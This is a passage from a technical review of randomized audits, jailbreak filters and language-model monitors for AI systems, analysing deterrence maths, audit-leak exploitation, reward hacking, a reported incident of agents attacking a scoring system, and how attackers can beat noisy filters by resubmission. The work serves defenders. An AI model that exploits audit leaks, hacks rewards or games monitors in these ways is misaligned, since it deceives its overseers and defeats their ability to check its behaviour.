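| 1 | 62.5% |
| below 0.25 | no rate is enough |

False alarms weaken the effect, because honest behavior is sometimes punished too. If 5 percent of inspections of honest behavior raise a false alarm, with the same loss of 9, the inspection rate needed rises from 12.5 to 13.2 percent.

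Bigger penalties don't always mean fewer violations, because the inspector has incentives as well. If everyone is honest, inspecting is a waste of effort, so inspectors cut back and cheating pays again. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, work out the balance point for two AI models in training, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. At that point

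audit rate = solver's extra reward for misbehaving ÷ (reward for passing − reward when caught)

Doubling the difference in the denominator halves the audit rate. The share of good answers stays the same, because it depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs.

An inspector can avoid this by committing to a rate and announcing it in advance, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In Avenhaus's model, the inspected party then acts legally. Commitment is probably easier for software than for people, since a program set to sample 12.5 percent of records every day will keep doing so when it finds nothing, while a person may be tempted to stop.

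How the operator spends a limited budget also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has m inspections for n periods and a violator who can count them as they happen. A violation is detected only if an inspection happens in the same period, and detection ends the game. With one inspection for three periods, and a penalty as large as the reward, the best plan is to inspect in the first, second or third period with probability ¼, ¼ and ½ respectively. The last period gets more weight because a patient violator waits to see whether the inspection has already happened. Von Stengel proves that an inspector who commits to such a schedule deters violations as long as inspections remain. Once they run out, the violator no longer risks detection. An operator can avoid this by deciding separately and at random whether to inspect each record, so that the budget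 never visibly reaches zero.

In the same analysis, the inspector can choose the best schedule without knowing how many violations the other side plans or has already committed undetected, provided the penalty grows in proportion to the reward.

### Keeping the draw secret

All of this assumes that nobody can tell in advance which cases the operator will inspect. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspection on Munich public transport, the best inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, so a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 would mean checking 5 percent of passengers. At equilibrium, the fines exactly pay for the inspectors. Munich's actual figures roughly matched the recommended rate, but in 1997 the fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. One likely reason, he writes, is that habitual fare dodgers recognize the inspectors and get away.

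Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, study the same weakness in random audits of AI agents. The operator audits a share ε of an agent's tasks, counts the violations and divides by ε to estimate the overall rate. If the agent can tell which tasks are audited, it can behave well on those. In a simulation of 500 tasks with 20 percent audited, an artificial agent that knew the draw attempted violations in 79.2 percent of tasks, while the estimate was 0.0 percent. The error in the estimate can reach

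(1 − ε) × D

where D measures how well the agent can distinguish audited tasks from unaudited ones, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. With a complete leak, auditing half of the tasks still allows an error of 50 percentage points. More audits can even make matters worse, because the operator becomes more confident in a wrong figure.

Real leaks can be subtle. On a monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, audits changed none of the agent's outputs but took measurably longer, and the agent's behavior could increase the difference. There is less evidence that current models exploit such leaks. One small OpenAI model attempted violations 7.5 percentage points more often in unaudited tasks when planted instructions told it to watch for a visible audit notice. Zhu and colleagues did not show that any real model used the timing difference or would look for audits without instructions.

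The simplest remedy is to draw the audit only after the agent's action is final, when a leak can no longer affect it. But an audit that late can't stop the action. If the audit has to come first, it should change nothing the agent can observe, or the operator should make a fresh draw for each action. A keyed draw calculated from the agent's history alone would give the same result whenever that history recurs, so Zhu and colleagues add a number that is unique to each task. A repeated situation then gets a new draw, and the agent can't learn which situations go unaudited. A filter should instead reuse the old draw for a repeated input, so that an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it.

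*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines a principal who hides from an AI whether its task is real or a test. This uncertainty may lead a misaligned AI either to reveal itself during a test or to behave well on real tasks.

### Random inspection of AI systems

Most of the recent proposals use the theory without testing it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends running audits at random as well as after alarms, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes planning audits of training data as a game in which the defender commits to a policy first and the attacker responds.

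The few experiments give mixed results. In a simulated oversight game, *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) compared audits that checked one randomly chosen claim in a report with audits that checked four. Bad approvals were rare in both cases, at 0.6 and 1.0 percent respectively, and the difference was within the noise. The paper attributes this to deterrence, since anyone who expects a random check has a reason to keep the whole report honest. But the one-claim audits had a failure rate of zero, compared with 26 percent for the four-claim audits. If one-claim audits seldom detected anything, it is hard to see why they would deter dishonesty.

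*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) has stronger evidence, and it goes against random inspection. The paper studies reward hacking, where a model in training learns to pass weak automatic tests without solving the problem. A stronger check that used more resources audited up to a third of the answers that passed, and any hack it found brought a penalty. On programming problems, targeted audits removed the hacking within about ten training steps in all three runs. With random audits under the same penalty and budget rule, hacking rose to between 36 and 52 percent of answers, compared with 53 percent without audits.

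Part of the difference is that targeted audits found more. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of them caught a hack, compared with 44 to 46 percent of random ones. The penalty may also have been too small for random audits to work. If it was about as large as the reward, the inspection-game condition would require catching half of all hacks, and auditing a third can't do that. An operator with good information about where violations are rewarded should probably aim most inspections there and keep some random ones to cover what that information misses.

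Training also works differently from deterrence. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a training penalty changes the model's weights, and the model need not reason about the risk of detection. Their method keeps adjusting the rewards of the solver and auditor because the balance between the two is unstable. On programming problems, it reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) by up to 52 percent. This result supports adaptive rewards, but the experiment doesn't isolate any benefit from unpredictable audits.

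### Where deterrence fails

The condition ad > G/(G + L) may be impossible to meet when the gain from a single act far exceeds any penalty. If the gain is 1,000 and the loss is still 9, the operator has to catch 99.1 percent of violations, which no inspection rate can achieve when d is 0.8. Inspection after the fact is weaker still, because an act that disables the operator or can't be undone may leave nobody to impose the loss. For such acts, the monitor has to block the act itself, so the relevant measure is the worst-case pass probability.

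Closing an attacker's account does little to deter them if they can easily replace it. If the loss of an account is worth a hundredth of what a success brings, the operator again has to catch about 99 percent of attempts. An attacker with a 1 percent pass probability and 100 accounts again has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, even if each account is closed after one failure. An attacker could realistically have that many accounts. Ullah and Khojasteh cite an Anthropic disclosure that a campaign to copy its Claude models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

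Deterrence also works only on an agent that responds to threats. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to weigh punishments as a state or a criminal does, and that the usual threats may not matter to it. A system that does expect inspection may respond by attacking the inspection. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) analyzes an incident of July 2026 in which 684 AI agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents could already produce the right answers by a shortcut, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. The scoring system in use made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, 97 were looking for access to the scoring system or information about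 it.

In Graber's model, an agent attacks only if its confidence that there will be a check exceeds

perceived risk of attacking ÷ (perceived risk + agents' ability to alter the record)

If the perceived risk is 1 and the ability to alter the record is 3, an agent that puts the chance of a check above 25 percent may attack. If the agents can't alter the record at all, the threshold is 100 percent and no agent attacks. Expecting an inspection makes an attack more attractive when the agent can alter the record. Graber fitted the model to a single incident, and it doesn't explain the few agents whose discoveries made the attack possible. The practical lesson for an operator is to store the records it samples where the monitored system can't change them.

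## Random perturbation in jailbreak filters

Companies that run language models try to block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Since 2023, researchers have adapted randomized smoothing to this task by randomly altering the prompt's text.

### Voting over altered prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, introduced the best-known filter of this kind. It handles each prompt in four steps:

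1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter a share q of the characters in each. The filter can insert new characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Use a judge, usually another program, to decide which responses count as jailbreaks.
4. If more than half of them do, return one of those responses. Otherwise, return one of the others.

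A common type of judge checks only whether the model refused, so it can't tell a harmful answer from a helpful answer to an innocent question. A filter with this kind of judge can't simply block harmful responses, so it relies on the model itself to refuse most of the altered copies.

Let α be the chance that one altered copy fails as a jailbreak. The filter stops the attack if at least half of the N copies fail, so

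protection = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is the chance of getting heads at least half the time in N flips of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The prompt's pass probability is one minus this figure.

| Chance that one copy fails (α) | Protection with 10 copies | Protection with 100 copies |
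|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 3% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 54% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 98% |
| 80% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency to refuse or comply. If the model refuses 80 percent of the copies, a vote over ten raises protection to 99.4 percent. If it refuses only 40 percent, the vote lowers protection to 36.7 percent, and adding copies lowers it further. Because ties count as blocked, the refusal rate above which a ten-copy vote helps is slightly below one half.

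Because the filter alters the prompt differently each time, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has about a 47 percent chance of getting through at least once, even if the filter blocks 99.4 percent of attempts.

Robey and colleagues first tested the filter against an automated attack that adds a string of seemingly meaningless characters to the end of a harmful request. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 98 percent of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, two openly available models. When the filter made more than six copies of each prompt and randomly swapped characters in each copy, both figures fell below 1 percent.

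Two copies already gave much of the benefit, because a prompt then succeeds only if both copies jailbreak the model. With 10 percent of the characters swapped, the attack succeeded 13.9 percent of the time on Vicuna and 3.1 percent on Llama 2. The judge may have misclassified some of these successes. Robey and colleagues note that heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the question made no sense, and that several judges count such replies as jailbreaks.

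The filter runs the model N times for every prompt and makes the model less useful. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering 5 percent of the characters in each of 20 copies of the prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7 to 70.3 percent and Vicuna's from 77.4 to 71.9 percent.

### The brittleness assumption

Robey and colleagues' certificate for SmoothLLM assumes that the string added by the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the string's characters change and works otherwise. Under this assumption, they can calculate α, the probability that the attack fails on a randomly altered copy of the prompt, as the probability that the alteration changes at least k characters of the string.

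In experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string added by the attack. Altering 10 percent of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If eight changes to the string are enough to break the attack, it fails on any one altered copy about 78 percent of the time, and a vote over ten copies blocks it 99 percent of the time. Altering 5 percent changes only eight characters, and all of them would have to fall in the string. The attack then fails on any one copy less than 1 percent of the time, and the vote gives almost no protection. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on k, the number of changes needed to break the attack, which the operator can't know for an attack nobody has seen.

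The Gaussian certificate for images needs no such assumption, because it uses votes counted on the actual input.

The assumption fits strings that an automated search has tuned character by character. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing 10 percent of such a string could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1 percent. A request reworded in ordinary language has no such string, and a few typos leave its meaning intact. α is then how often the model refuses the request when it contains typos. Against an attack that uses another language model to reword requests, SmoothLLM halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

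In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) conclude that this kind of certificate applies only when the harmful effect comes from a short, separable piece of text. When the whole prompt carries the harmful intent instead, the vote mostly reproduces what the model would have done without it.

### Allowing for rare survivors

Even for meaningless strings, the k-unstable assumption is too strict. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how the success of attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2 falls as more characters change. It fell roughly exponentially and leveled off above zero. For swapped characters on Llama 2, the success rate after k changes was about

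0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

so about 1.3 percent of attacks would still work however many characters changed.

They therefore replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one, in which an attack still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. This gives a lower bound on α:

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[ at least k altered characters fall in the added string ]

In their worked example, an operator wants at least 95 percent protection and accepts an ε of 5 percent. The success rate given by the formula falls below 5 percent at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the filter alters 24. They say ten copies are typically enough.

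Two copies would be enough under these assumptions. At least six of the 24 alterations fall in the string about 98 percent of the time, so α is at least 0.93, and the chance that the jailbreak works in both copies is at most about 0.5 percent. The guarantee is therefore limited by whether ε is right, not by the number of copies.

The estimate of ε is weak because the measured success rate is an average over many attack prompts, while the formula requires a limit that holds for each one. An average of 5 percent could mean that every prompt still works after 5 percent of alterations, in which case voting stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that one prompt in 20 still works after almost every alteration, and voting would let that prompt through nearly every time. An attacker who can compare prompts will choose the ones that withstand the most alterations.

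Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker neither knows the random draws nor adapts to the filter. They tested only two models, each with 7 billion parameters, and warn that the curves may not hold for other models or attacks.

### Certificates from coverage

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes another filter, erase-and-check, whose certificate doesn't depend on the attack being brittle. To guard against strings added at the end of a prompt, it removes the last token (a word or part of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It flags the prompt if a safety filter flags the original or any shortened version.

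If the attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system flags the attacked prompt at least as often as the safety filter flags the original request. An operator can measure this guarantee on ordinary harmful requests without running any attack.

With Llama 2 as the safety filter, the guaranteed detection rate was 92 percent on 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, it was 100 percent on 120 requests. For strings of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version correctly passed about 97 percent of harmless prompts, and the DistilBERT version about 98 percent.

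The erasing involves no random draws, but Llama 2's verdicts varied from run to run, so Kumar and colleagues averaged over 60,000 samples to estimate its detection rate. The theorem still holds for a filter with random verdicts, but guarantees only the average detection rate on a single attempt.

The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 30 tokens and a limit of six erased tokens, the filter has to check this many shortened versions:

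| Where the attacker can add tokens | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | 165 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,211 |

With DistilBERT, checking for up to six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried checking only a random sample of the shortened versions of each prompt. For strings added at the end and a limit of 20 tokens, checking 30 percent of the versions detected more than 90 percent of attacked prompts. But the sampled method has no certificate, because it may skip the version with only the added tokens removed.

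The high detection rate again depends on attacks being brittle. Checking six of the 20 versions detects 90 percent of attacks only if about six versions of a typical prompt would each trigger the filter, so removing part of the string must often be enough. In the worst case, only the version with the whole string removed triggers the filter. A random sample of six includes that version 30 percent of the time, so the prompt passes 70 percent of the time. The full check would flag it every time, so random sampling saves computation but loses that guarantee.

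The guarantee also depends on how the method combines the filter's verdicts. Kumar and colleagues flag a prompt if any of its shortened versions triggers the filter, and they compared this rule with a majority vote over the same versions. Neither rule uses random draws. With a limit of 20 tokens, their rule guarantees detection for added strings of up to 20 tokens. The majority vote guarantees it only up to 10, because a longer string would still be partly present in too many versions.

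SmoothLLM could use a similar rule and refuse a prompt whenever the model refuses any of its altered copies. If the model refuses each copy of a harmful prompt 40 percent of the time, a majority vote over ten copies lets the prompt through 63 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent under the stricter rule. But if the model refuses 2 percent of the copies of a harmless prompt, the stricter rule refuses that prompt 18 percent of the time.

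Random deletion can also give a certificate without assuming that the attack is brittle. Suppose each copy keeps a random 10 of a prompt's 100 words, and the attacker can replace five of the 100. About 58 percent of copies contain none of the replaced words, so the attack can lower the share of flagged copies by at most 42 percentage points. A filter that flags at least 92 percent of such copies of the original request would therefore still flag a majority after the attack. As in smoothing for images, the random draws only estimate the share of all possible copies that the filter flags, which is fixed for a given prompt. However, it is difficult to recognize a harmful request from a tenth of its words.

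*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) bases its certificate on random deletion because Gaussian noise isn't well defined for text, which is made of separate symbols. It keeps the operator's instructions and the chat formatting fixed and assumes the attack is confined to the user's query.

### Rewriting the altered copies

SmoothLLM makes the model less useful partly because random typos make prompts harder for it to read. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the typos with changes that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases, and trains a small network to choose among them. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of change. Its filter randomly alters characters or words in each copy of the prompt, rewrites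 the copy as normal text, runs the model on the result, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse.

Their theorem gives the single-copy refusal rate needed for protection of at least 1 − ε:

α ≥ ½ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N )

For ten copies and 95 percent protection, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. By the exact formula for the vote, an α of about 0.70 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight.

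The theorem applies to any filter that votes in this way, but an operator still has to know α. Lin and colleagues assume that α rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that the filter alters. If it does, enough alteration always brings α above the threshold. But for a request in ordinary language, α may hardly rise, and then no amount of alteration would guarantee protection.

The table compares several filters on Vicuna. It gives the success rates of three attacks, then the share of ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly.

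| Filter | Meaningless strings | Reworded requests | Mixed strategies | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

The disrupt-and-rectify filter blocks more attacks than SmoothLLM and reduces usefulness much less. Erase-and-check blocks the most, but it roughly halves the share of instructions followed. That loss is much larger than would be expected from Kumar and colleagues' figures, possibly because their harmless prompts averaged only about 15 tokens. All the filters are much weaker against reworded requests and mixed strategies than against meaningless strings. In adaptive evaluations, attacks on the smoothing filters have succeeded about as often as in standard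 tests or somewhat more often, but still less often than attacks on unprotected models.

The rewriting seems to matter more than the number of votes. Without it, the success rate of meaningless strings on Vicuna rose from 0 to 7.2 percent. In a test on Llama 2, the success rate was 0 to 0.8 percent with ten copies and still only 0.5 to 1.0 percent with two, depending on the kind of alteration. Using two copies instead of ten cut the running time from 7.7 to 1.6 seconds.

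The table doesn't show whether making the alterations unpredictable helps. The attack prompts were built against unprotected models, so they couldn't have been tailored to any particular alterations. A filter that chose its alterations once at random and reused them for every prompt would probably block just as many attacks.

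## Sampled verdicts in language-model monitors

Many newer monitors are language models that read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and write a verdict. Such a monitor can flag a record on one run and pass it on the next, even when no filter has altered the text. The flag probability p is the share of runs on which the monitor flags a given record, so a harmful record passes with probability 1 − p.

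### Why reruns disagree

Part of the variation comes from sampling, since an unusual word early in the monitor's reasoning can lead to a different verdict. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't make verdicts fully consistent. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of inconsistent verdicts fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for one small OpenAI model, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for another.

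Much of the remaining variation probably comes from other people's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, and the batch size affects the rounding. In a 2025 analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Thinking Machines Lab identified varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent output.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* measured how often this changes a token. A small model processed the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and its most likely next token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19 percent. All 62 changes came from the 4 percent of steps where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Small rates add up over a long text, and on a set of math word problems, 53.8 percent of a model's full answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Most such differences won't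 change the verdict, but a monitor that reasons at length has more chances to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a retitled version of the study by Yuan and colleagues, also found larger variation in reasoning models than in others.

Rerunning the small model with the same batch size gave identical results every time. An operator who sends a record to a temperature-zero monitor five times in a row, on a server with little other traffic, may therefore get the same verdict each time. To get five separate draws, the operator needs a temperature above zero.

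### How often safety verdicts change

Most studies of verdict stability concern judges that rank chatbots. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) covers a task much closer to monitoring. Its judges read records of AI agents' actions together with a written safety policy and answered "safe" or "unsafe". Each judge read each record three times at temperature zero. The researchers then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed.

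| Judge | Disagreement between identical reruns | Extra disagreement after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | none |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |

A verdict that stays the same across reruns can still change with the wording. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always gave the same verdict on reruns, yet it was the most sensitive of the five judges to wording. Adding the two columns makes the judges look much more alike, with totals between about 4 and 9 percent. The most disruptive rewording only moved the policy's exceptions to the front, and it changed up to 9.1 percent of one judge's verdicts beyond the ordinary variation.

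An average like this can hide a few very unstable records. If a monitor gives a particular verdict on a record with probability p, two sampled verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42 percent when p is 0.7 and 2 percent when p is 0.99. The 6.8 percent for GPT-5.4-mini could come from about one record in six with p at 0.7, with verdicts that never change on the rest. Ayyagari found instability concentrated in this way among chatbot judges.

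In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its operators don't share. The monitors gave each record a suspicion score from 1 to 10, sampled at temperature 1. They ran a selection of the monitors three times on each of two sets of synthetic records. Each monitor's overall performance varied little between runs compared with the differences between monitors. They concluded that sampling noise mattered less than the choice of test records.

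A stable overall detection rate helps people compare monitors, but it doesn't show how stable the verdict on a single record is, and an attacker with one harmful record to hide cares about that verdict. If a monitor flags each of 1,000 harmful records with probability p = 0.7, its detection rate will stay within about 3 percentage points of 70 percent on nearly every run, while each record still has a 30 percent chance of passing. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found the same pattern when a judge compared two closely matched chatbots. An unchanged rerun altered 21.2 percent of the outcomes on individual prompts, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The paper notes that a judge used for safety classification would need its own measurement.

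### Combining five verdicts

An operator can run the monitor several times and combine the verdicts. If the runs are independent, the formula for voting over altered prompts also applies here. The table uses it for a harmless record that the monitor flags 5 percent of the time and for two harmful records.

| Rule | Harmless, p = 0.05 | Harmful, p = 0.7 | Harmful, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 5.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
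| Flag if any of five flags | 22.6% | 99.8% | 83.2% |
| Flag if at least two flag | 2.3% | 96.9% | 47.2% |
| Flag if a majority flags | 0.1% | 83.7% | 16.3% |

A majority vote catches more of the harmful records that the monitor usually recognizes than a single draw does, but fewer of those it usually misses. The "any" rule catches most of both, but it raises about 2,260 false alarms on 10,000 harmless records, compared with 500 for a single draw and 12 for the majority vote.

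A majority vote is often a poor threshold for a monitor. Requiring two flags out of five does better than a single draw in every column. With 100 draws, an operator who flags every record with at least 15 flags would catch both harmful records and pass the harmless one more than 99.9 percent of the time. More draws give a better estimate of p, which the operator can then compare with a threshold. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, for any randomized classifier with two verdicts, some fixed threshold on p is at least as robust as acting on a single draw.

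No threshold helps with a harmful record whose p is lower than that of ordinary harmless traffic. If an attacker can word a record so that the monitor flags it 3 percent of the time, the monitor flags it less often than the harmless record in the table, and repeated draws only measure that low rate more precisely. Extra draws take more computation, though they make it harder to get a record through by resubmitting it.

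Asking a monitor for a score may give the same information as averaging several verdicts, with less computation. Storf and colleagues compared the two approaches using partial AUROC, a measure of how many harmful records a monitor catches while its false-alarm rate stays below 20 percent. Guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, one yes-or-no verdict scored 0.27 and the average of five scored 0.50. A single score from 1 to 10 reached 0.91 with a fifth of the computation of the five verdicts. Part of the gap may come from the measure itself, because a yes-or-no monitor has one fixed false-alarm rate and scores low if that rate is too high.

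### Why repeated verdicts share mistakes

The voting table treats p as known for each record, but in practice it varies widely from record to record. If a monitor has a p of 0.95 on half of all harmful records and 0.05 on the other half, a single draw catches 50 percent of them overall. All five draws miss about 39 percent of harmful records, nearly all from the half that the monitor usually misses. If each draw had an independent 50 percent chance of catching every harmful record, all five would miss only 3 percent (0.5⁵). The draws tend to miss the same records because they use the same model and prompt on each one.

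Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on 2,904 records of coding sessions with inserted failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorized deletions, and asked for severity scores from 1 to 10. For most models, averaging repeated scores from the same model barely improved accuracy, because repetition cancels noise but not bias. Getting the second score from a different model worked better in almost all cases. The strongest models gained least from repetition because their scores hardly varied.

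Combining different models helps because their biases partly offset each other. Claude models tended to score a violation as less severe when it looked like local development work, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did this least. Errors were more alike within the Claude and GPT families, with correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between the two GPT models. The Gemini models showed no such pattern.

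The best group of three models did only slightly better than the best single model, though. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference scores, compared with 0.90 for the single model. Apollo Research chose that group using the same data it tested on, so the true gain may be smaller. Other language models produced the reference scores, so the test would not reveal an error common to all the models.

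A standard formula converts correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

equivalent number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a ρ of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong about a third of the time, so nine independent models would all be wrong on roughly one item in 20,000. These nine were all wrong on 51 items out of 1,000.

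For a monitor, those shared errors matter more than the average accuracy. If nine models all miss the same 5 percent of harmful records, no rule for combining their verdicts can catch those records. Kohli's panel also had little or no advantage over its best member. The panel's accuracy was 72.0 percent against the best member's 71.8 on one dataset, and 77.7 against 84.2 on another. The task deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the models' errors could be correlated quite differently on blatant harm.

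Changing the prompt seems no more reliable than changing the model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. However, Weng and colleagues found that rewording the policy changed each model's verdicts on a largely different set of records. Averaging over several wordings might therefore remove some mistakes that repeated draws leave in place. Weng and colleagues propose this but have not tested it.

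### Monitors that compare two runs

Some violations don't show up in any single record. Suppose a company's assistant tells a customer that the delivery address on file is 12 Mill Road. The reply looks the same whether the address belongs to this customer or another. A monitor can find out by running the request again with the other customer's data changed. If the address changes too, the reply depended on data it should not have used. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, built test cases like this, in which a single record carries no information about whether a leak occurred. Language-model monitors scored 50.5 percent on single records, where guessing would score 50 percent. With two real runs and an explicit instruction to compare them, they averaged 90.0 percent. A monitor asked to imagine the second run scored 50.4 percent.

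Here the randomness is in the monitored system, and it makes the defender's job harder. The obvious rule, blocking the reply if the two runs differ, would block nearly everything. Xu points out that the rule's false-alarm rate equals the chance that two innocent runs differ, and a language model that samples its words will phrase almost every reply differently.

A monitor can instead estimate how often each answer occurs under each condition. If the other customer's data shifts the probabilities of the answers by a total of ε, Xu proves that detecting the shift takes on the order of

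1/ε²

runs per condition. A shift of 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 runs, and a shift of 1 point on the order of 10,000. For a system without randomness, one run per condition would do. An attacker who estimates a noisy monitor's pass probability faces the same arithmetic.

Comparing only the relevant part of the reply avoids most of this drawback. Monitors that compared just the requested value and ignored the phrasing scored 88.4 percent with two runs, 99.3 percent with four and 99.8 percent with eight. But this comparison misses leaks elsewhere in the reply.

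| Comparison | Leaks in the requested value | Leaks elsewhere in the reply | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Comparing more details quickly raises the false alarm rate. If a reply has ten details and each independently varies between runs 10 percent of the time for harmless reasons, at least one will differ in 65 percent of innocent pairs of replies.

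Xu also gave seven models an unusable rule, "block if anything differs". Six of them ignored harmless differences in phrasing and did much better than the seventh, which applied the rule literally and scored about 55 percent. An operator therefore can't count on a model to correct a bad instruction.

For leaks between customers, removing the randomness may be the better solution. An innocent reply shouldn't depend on the other customer's data, so with a fixed seed and arithmetic that doesn't change with the batch, two innocent runs should match word for word, and the simple rule would work again. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, this kind of arithmetic can halve a model's speed, but the operator would need it only for the requests it checks. Removing the randomness wouldn't help test whether a model flatters its users, because the second run has to change the user's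 own message, and an honest model may reasonably phrase its reply differently.

### Training against a noisy score

A developer may also use a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches, by rewarding outputs that pass. If sampling noise made this kind of learning impossible, a random monitor would be safe from a model in training, but the mathematics of the standard method rules that out. Policy-gradient training adjusts a model in the direction

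E[ R · ∇ log π(a) ]

where a is an output, π(a) is the probability that the model produces it, R is the reward and E is the average over many outputs. The only gradient in the formula belongs to the model in training. The method needs no gradient from the monitor, only its scores, so there is nothing for the monitor's randomness to hide.

Suppose the reward is r(a) + n, where r(a) is the average score of an output and n is noise that averages zero for every output. The noise adds E[ n · ∇ log π(a) ] to the average update direction, which is zero. Individual steps vary more, but their average direction doesn't change. If passing earns a reward of 1 and a flag earns 0, the average reward is the probability of passing, so training pushes the model toward outputs that are more likely to pass.

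The noise does slow learning. If two outputs have pass probabilities of 60 and 50 percent, one verdict on each gives almost no information about which is more likely to pass. It takes about 50 verdicts on each before the noise in the comparison is as small as the 10-point difference, and a large training run can easily collect that many. If some verdicts also flip at random regardless of the output, the number needed grows by the same factor as in the label-only attack of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Methods that keep only the highest-scoring of many outputs follow the average score less closely, because the top score is partly luck.

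A majority vote changes the reward used in training. In the voting table, replacing a single draw with a majority of five lowers one harmful record's pass probability from 30 to 16.3 percent and raises the other's from 70 to 83.7 percent. This makes it easier for training to find the kind of harm that the monitor tends to miss. Where the monitor flags nearly everything, the vote makes this harder, because so few outputs pass that they provide little training signal.

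Sampling a monitor's verdict repeatedly doesn't remove its systematic misses. If audits are too rare or penalties too small, cheating still raises average reward and the model will still learn to cheat in training, as probably happened with the random audits in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*.

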